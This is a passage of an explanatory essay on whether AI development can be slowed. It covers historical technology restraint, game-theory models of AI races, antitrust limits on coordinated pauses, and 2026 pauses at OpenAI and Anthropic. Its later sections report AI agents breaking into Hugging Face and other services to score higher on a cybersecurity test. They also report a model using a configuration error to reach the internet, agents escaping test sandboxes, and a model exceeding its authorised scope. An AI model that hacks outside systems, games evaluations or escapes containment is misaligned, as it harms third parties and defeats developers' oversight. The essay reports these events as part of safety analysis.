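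Whether people agree that a technology is harmful may matter more than any of this. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that nuclear weapons killed people, and the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer in 1985 helped persuade governments to restrict the chemicals responsible. Accidents can shape opinion long after they happen, and Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But European protesters defeated genetically modified crops without such a disaster, so a halt to AI wouldn't necessarily require one.

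### The sceptic's reply

Mechanize accepts that societies have given up some technologies but thinks those were easy to give up. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and the major powers built them. The company grants that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argues that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology. It concludes that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

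Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He argues that for technologies that spread through the whole economy, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press until 1727 but eventually adopted one. *Efficacy of AI Activism* replies that adoption can take a very long time, and that a much shorter pause might be enough to make AI safe.

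Drago objects that Mechanize's rule is unfalsifiable, because if a society gives up a technology, Mechanize can say that the advantage wasn't overwhelming after all. We can test the rule by judging the advantage on what people believed before they decided. Sweden's supreme commander counts against the rule, since he thought nuclear weapons would decide his country's survival and didn't get them. But much of the evidence still fits the rule. Swedish politicians doubted that a few bombs would help much, and the American and Soviet governments, which had no such doubts about their own bombs, never gave them up.

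Mechanize's other examples are less convincing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In both cases, a government tried to keep foreigners from using a technology that it continued to use itself. The foreigners could see that the technology worked, and they had every reason to evade the rules. These failures are good evidence that a country couldn't keep advanced AI to itself, but much weaker evidence that an agreement under which the leading countries all stop would fail.

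Rival states have agreed to hold back technologies they wanted, though the best example is only a partial precedent for AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted each side to a small number of defences against long-range missiles. Both wanted these defences but held back because they feared that building them would lead the other side to build more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Maas also credits treaty commitments, along with worries about risk, for American decisions not to pursue several space-based systems. However, the missile defences of 1972 worked badly and made money only for the arms industry, so both sides gave up less than they would by holding back AI.

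Very few cases combine high profit, high military value and rapid progress, and restraint has not clearly succeeded in any of them. But with so few attempts, this is weak evidence that restraint can't work. Most of the failures also involved nuclear weapons, at a time when the two leading powers barely trusted each other enough to talk. The record suggests that restraint is unlikely but not impossible.

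A more serious difficulty is that AI might require more complete restraint than past technologies did. Korzekwa observes that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one. Germany reduced its own risk by closing its reactors even though France kept running dozens. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would still fail. Slowing progress or keeping the number of developers small would still be worthwhile if the extra time made the first such system safer.

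It may also be easier to prevent an invention than to stop others from copying it. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the AI Impacts cases, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of future profit, and that countries that flout international norms seldom have all four. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. If he's right, a halt is more likely to work before anyone builds AGI than afterwards. His argument may not hold for China, whose AI companies have most of what he lists and work outside the reach of American law.

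A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay argued that the benefits of AI are much easier to realise than those of nuclear power. A company can train and release a model within a year and may break even a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to support strict rules. This is a fair objection to giving up AI altogether, but under a halt companies could keep selling their existing models. By Mechanize's own account, restraint is easier when there is a good substitute, and the obvious substitute for the next model is the current one. How well the current model substitutes depends on how much better the next one would be, and developers are spending as if they expect an enormous improvement.

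## Why do developers and states keep going when many say they want to slow down?

Many of the people building the next models want to be able to slow down. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so signatories may not want a slowdown yet, though some do. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought that people would have to coordinate a slowdown to survive it (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma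 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

The signatories may be sincere and still keep developing AI at full speed. A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers (80,000 Hours, 2026). Every company could believe that a slowdown would make AI safer, and none might want to go first. How hard this problem is to solve depends on what each company would do if it knew the others were slowing down too.

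### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

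A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the most capable team will usually win anyway, so no team gains much by skimping on safety.

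Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all *n* teams take the same precautions and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

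*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the formulas for teams that know more, when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
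|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them makes a disaster more likely here. But adding teams can make it less likely if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

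Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes complete precautions only if it is ahead of the second team by at least *e*, so a close race between bitter rivals is the most dangerous kind.

In this model, somebody always builds the AI. Teams can be careful, but they can't stop or make agreements with each other. We can therefore use the model to explain why a race might be dangerous, but not to judge whether the teams could end it.

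### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this to states. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so by this measure a state that pauses always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so no level of risk could make slowing worthwhile to a state with these preferences. That may be a fair description of a government that fears defeat in the next few years more than extinction later, but the paper doesn't show that governments have these preferences.

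Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the game may be a stag hunt instead. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other will, and by defecting if the other will not, like two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. AI development may fit this pattern because, if a catastrophe would be bad enough, a country might not want anyone to rush, including itself.

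He gives some figures for a race between two countries. If you build superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction. If your rival does, the chance is 60 percent, because you think you are more careful. If neither of you rushes, it is 10 percent. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good the surviving worlds would be, so the values that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a world order led by you 100, one led by your rival 20 and a shared one 70, and that you have equal chances of winning if you both rush. Your expected payoffs are then:

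- Both slow: 0.9 × 70 = 63
- Only you rush: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- Only your rival rushes: 0.4 × 20 = 8
- Both rush: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 8 = 29

If your rival slows, you get 63 by slowing and 50 by rushing, so you should slow. If your rival rushes, you get 8 by slowing and 29 by rushing, so you should rush. Let *q* be the probability that your rival will slow. Slowing is better for you when

63*q* + 8(1 − *q*) > 50*q* + 29(1 − *q*)

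which is true when *q* is more than 21/34, or about 62 percent. A government that gave its rival an even chance of slowing would rush, although it would much prefer that both slowed. If both governments reason this way, each will confirm the other's pessimism.

How much trust you need depends partly on enmity. If you thought an order led by your rival would be worth 60 instead of 20, you would need to be only 50 percent confident that your rival would slow, because you would lose less if you were wrong.

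Small changes can also turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared order is worth less than about 56 to you, slowing together is worth less than the 50 you would get by rushing alone, so you should rush even if your rival slows. The same is true if you think your own project has only a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, because rushing alone is then worth 0.9 × 100, or 90, compared with 63 for slowing together. You would still prefer both slowing to both rushing, which would give you 49, but you would cheat on an agreement if you could get away with it. With the original risks, if a shared order is worth less than about 32 to you, you would prefer a race to an agreement.

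Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which slowing down is the best choice even if a rival rushes, because a second reckless project would add to the danger. With the values above, this holds only if the risk of extinction exceeds about 87 percent when both rush, compared with 60 percent when only the rival does. That is possible, but few people's estimates are that extreme.

The kind of game determines what an agreement has to contain. In a stag hunt, inspectors who could show each side that the other had slowed might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still want to rush even if it were certain the other had slowed, so the agreement would also need penalties. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".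 A player in a stag hunt would have those preferences, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to claim them, since it would benefit if its rivals slowed.

### When rivals can respond to each other

A real race lasts for years, and competitors can react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits and can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold represents the progress of safety research and institutions. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

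When the effective disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain a slower pace. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, they can keep to the pace of safety progress, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, either outcome can sustain itself. Here α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β is how fast it shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

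In the middle range, the race is a stag hunt played out over time. Slowing is more profitable than racing if each firm expects the other to slow once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit won't accept it.

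The results also suggest that firms shouldn't wait too long to slow down. Even when firms follow the slower strategy, a leader whose capability is already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because it would otherwise have to give up too much growth and live with the existing danger for too long while safety caught up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with a similar pattern. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of a setback from unsafe development is below about 52 percent, both choose to be unsafe. Between 52 and 92 percent, they could end up both safe or both unsafe, and above 92 percent both choose to be safe. The percentages depend on the game's rewards, but both models imply that the size of the risk determines which kind of game the developers are playing.

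Secrecy makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms keep new AI models in-house for some time before releasing them, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, firms can then sustain the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, because teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival's acceleration by speeding up themselves, but only if they see it. Transparency probably helps developers who are trying to keep to a slower pace, but it may make things worse if they are racing regardless.

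### What a company loses by slowing alone

OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. This makes sense for a company that sees no point in being careful alone, but if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to relax their requirements too.

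*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the reasons for racing. In Gan's model, three companies each decide how much of their compute to use to make their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but a company that speeds up ignores the losses it might cause the other two. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, which one of the three will win however fast they go.

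In this model, the three companies, if left to themselves, take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximised their combined value, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. The rule counts only value to the companies, so in the model racing is against their own interests. If only one company slowed to the pace set by the rule, the others would cut the share of compute they spend on this research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what all three would achieve by slowing down together.

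The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53 percent with two racing to 81 percent with four. This agrees with the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Gan's figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that speed, but it isn't evidence that competition is that strong. On these assumptions, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (a measure of accumulated risk, slightly different from the probability of catastrophe) by 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points would be enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the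 8.3 points.

Automated research could put a company that slows down alone even further behind. Today, a company that pauses for a month lets its competitors gain roughly a month. But 80,000 Hours points out that a rival with AI that could do all the work of AI research might make several months' progress in that time and be working even faster by the end of it.

### How much of a lead is there to spend?

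A developer that is well ahead can slow down without anyone's agreement. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company six months ahead of its rivals could spend nearly six months on safety and still be in front, but the same lead would last only two months if their research became three times as fast.

No American company seems to have much of a lead over the others to give up by pausing. Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI both dominate the frontier, which implies that neither is far ahead of the other. On an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk in September 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a company can't be sure how long it could pause without losing its lead, and will probably err on the side of pausing less.

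The United States has more of a lead over China. Alberto considers China well behind, and Anthropic claims in a paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028 that democracies have a "substantial lead in compute". Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip exports, so it has a reason to stress both that the lead is large and that America could easily lose it.

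A lead in compute doesn't guarantee a lead in capability. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and it reportedly used a fraction of the compute to train it. The model was open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained network for anyone to run or modify. Open-weight models reduce the leaders' advantage, because a group that could never afford to train a frontier model can start from a published one. If the leading companies agreed to halt, others could still use and modify the models they had already downloaded.

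Gan finds a possible advantage in openness. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This is unlikely to work in practice because companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

A large national lead has mixed effects on the chances of an agreement. In the example above, the two sides had equal chances of winning. Suppose instead that the United States would win a race with 90 percent probability, and that each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 20. If both rush, the race is worth 45.8 to the United States but only 12.2 to China. Because the United States expects to win, it has more to lose by trusting its rival, and should slow only if it is at least 74 percent confident that China will. China needs to be only 24 percent confident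 that the United States will slow.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government has so far acted as if it expects to win the AI race. Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026, and ChinaTalk reports that he called the whole thing a conspiracy. Later that month he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Trump seems willing to support safety measures as long as they don't slow American companies down.

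There is less evidence about China. The attack on Amodei's plan in the state-run newspaper Global Times may reflect official thinking, but it isn't a government's reply to an offer. At about the same time, ChinaTalk described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank", which doesn't suggest that anyone had told them to slow down.

The Global Times' complaint about American hegemony has substance. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead, and China might value that arrangement at much less than the 70 assumed for a shared order. At a value below about 56, China would do better to rush even if it believed every American promise. An agreement would then have to give China something besides safety, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of existing models. American officials who see their lead as the main protection against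 China would find that hard to accept.

Public statements are also a poor guide to what a government would do if its rival made a credible offer, because a government that wants an agreement has a reason to hide its eagerness, and one that doesn't may feign interest to look reasonable. Carlsmith thinks people rely too heavily on the present political climate and underestimate how much it could change once AI visibly transforms the economy.

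### Disagreement about the danger

A player who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down. Under the illustrative payoffs, a government that thinks its own project carries less than a 37 percent risk of extinction should rush even if its rival is going slowly, because its expected payoff from rushing is then higher than the 63 it gets if both slow down.

Many informed people put the risk well below that. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) at 25 percent by 2100. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent assumes full-speed development, so it should be higher than the others, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

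Governments can still have reason to cooperate when they think the risk is low. Suppose a government thinks that rushing carries a 10 percent risk and that slowing together with its rival would reduce it to 2 percent. If the rival slows, the government should too, provided it values a shared order at least 92 percent as much as an order of its own. Two allies might value a shared order that highly, but the United States and China probably don't.

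Each player may also think that the danger comes mainly from the others. Felstead observes that each frontier company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Carlsmith's figures likewise assume that you think your project is 10 percentage points safer than your rival's. If your rival thinks the same about you, at least one of you is wrong, but you both have an extra reason to rush. Carlsmith also warns that a player who doesn't believe in the risk at all might refuse even an agreement that bound everyone. That would be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players at least want an agreement.

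Events can change these beliefs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that Altman said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. The writer Jasmine Sun argued on ChinaTalk that journalists who had dismissed such risks as speculative changed their minds once AI had attacked a company. Lambert, on the same podcast, called extinction "a very, very big jump" from what the agents had done. Both reactions are plausible, so another incident might not bring the players to agree. People can accept that AI is dangerous enough to regulate but think the risk of extinction is far too small to justify giving up a race.

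### What companies may legally agree

American antitrust law may forbid companies that want to slow down from agreeing to do so together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be promising each other not to build or sell new models.

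The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself to pause under public pressure, there would be no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract between the companies would be riskiest. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but a court might still notice that one company's failed test restricts another's output. The notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

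Companies couldn't count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe for people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

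Antitrust law mainly closes off the option of companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. It doesn't explain why they keep racing, since any of them could slow down alone or lobby for a law that bound them all. The federal government could make such agreements possible again. In February, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). Felstead would like the guidance to explain when the agencies would weigh a pause on its merits. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

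### Why a national law is easier than a treaty

A law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It could also change the incentive to rush. In the game, a player that thinks its own project has only a 10 percent risk gains 27 points by rushing rather than slowing if its rival slows, and 41 if its rival rushes. A penalty of more than 41 points would make slowing the better choice in either case, even for a company that didn't believe in the danger or trust its competitors.

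Governments already have the means to impose such penalties on companies within their borders. They can demand records, send inspectors, fine a company more than it could earn by cheating, and imprison its executives. Carlsmith argues that solving such problems is one of the main purposes of a state, and that AI companies could reasonably be expected to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and commercial aircraft. He is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreement, but less so about national regulation. Obstacles include lobbying by the companies and the suspicion that strict rules would protect the leading ones from new competitors.

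A national law can bind companies that would rather race, but no one can penalise the United States or China in the same way. A world government could, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone should want one, given the dangers of concentrating so much power. States have to rely on treaties, inspections, export controls and threats, and a powerful state can withdraw from a treaty or resist a threat. Each major power therefore has to believe that an international agreement would leave it better off than racing.

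A national halt also has a time limit if other countries don't join it. American regulators could slow all their own companies at once without any of them losing ground to the others, but the country's lead over China would shrink. If that lead is a year, a halt could last up to a year before China moved ahead, and less if Chinese developers can copy published methods or obtain more chips. The government could use that time to negotiate. To extend the halt without falling behind, it would need China to stop as well, and a way to check that China had.

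## What have the slowdowns tried so far achieved?

No government has yet ordered AI developers to stop or slow down. The attempts so far have been requests, promises and companies' voluntary pauses, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023.

### A letter without a pause

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company agreed to pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and didn't commit to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI.

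Even so, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months. OpenAI's rivals were still catching up, so the lack of a better model doesn't show that the laboratories complied. Releases during a pause also don't show that a company broke it, because the company may have trained those models earlier.

Governments paid more attention to AI later that year. The letter may have helped, though ChatGPT's popularity would probably have drawn their attention anyway. President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Neither measure restricted training, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

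Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the risks of the early models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. We can learn little from the letter about whether a pause was feasible, because no government tried to enforce one and the companies lost nothing by ignoring it.

### Promises with an exit

Anthropic had made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 clause about less careful rivals had already created a similar exception.

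In a close race, a promise with such conditions requires very little. Anthropic has also said it would expect to slow down if the other frontier developers verifiably did so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. That description is fair only while nobody can check what the rivals are doing.

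The wording of the pledges was a poor predictor of what the companies would do. Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, it and OpenAI had paused some of their training anyway, without waiting for rivals to agree.

### OpenAI's interruptions

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services.

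OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it voluntarily told the White House.

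OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The company had also extended its monitoring of what models do during training, an ongoing measure that it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

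OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and on 1 September it judged Astra safe enough to release. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to the Wall Street Journal had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

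The September pause was short but useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. Engineers then repaired the weaknesses. But the episode suggests that OpenAI had restarted too early in August, since its weeks of work on containment had missed these routes.

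### Anthropic's delay

In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June, probably losing much of a several-month lead. At the end of August, the company disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

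Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He was worried by the acceleration in AI research and by the Hugging Face break-in, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once. The essay links to the employees' letter of July, which its title echoes.

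In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no specific incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January.

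Small-scale research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. This would give people time to study a new model before it is used to build the next one.

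| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins by AI agents |
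| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as a trial | Time to study the model |

Despite these measures, Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

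Only the first of these reasons has much to do with feasibility, and it doesn't apply to a halt that China joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If not, Amodei must think that the benefits and the prospects for safety are enough to rule one out, and he would need to defend those claims in more detail than he has so far. The promise to stop also implies that Anthropic, at least, could stop. It is less clear whether the company would recognise that it had reached that point, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would.

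### How much time would these measures gain?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have tested Amodei's measures in their model of AI progress. They look mainly at two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would let companies fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland estimates that if companies kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

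That is a surprisingly small effect for a six-week delay, probably because the pretraining delay happens only once. A company goes through the waiting period again with every new model, so those delays add up, and each wait also keeps a better model from speeding up work on its successor. During the pretraining delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, so in January they will be able to start a better training run than they could have started in November.

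All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and the model can't be tested against a past case because nobody has automated AI research. The figures for the legal wait also assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

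Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He and Lifland could both be right. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay may set Anthropic back a lot against its competitors even if it hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system.

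A bigger problem for Amodei's plan is that the measures he has specified fall well short of his own target. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland estimates that the legal wait would provide only two to five months. An agency could extend the wait, and Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block dangerous models, which might add more time. Lifland thinks that even a year or two wouldn't be enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement.

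### Could anyone outside tell?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original schedule, nobody will see the day pretraining starts, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. The 14-day wait is also hard to verify. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt, and which counts as capabilities research, and Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check which jobs use the new model.

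The delay probably did happen. Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, writing that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus. The Tech Trenches post accepts this but criticizes Anthropic for describing the delay to investors as a business risk and then, eleven days after its shares began trading, to the public as an act of leadership.

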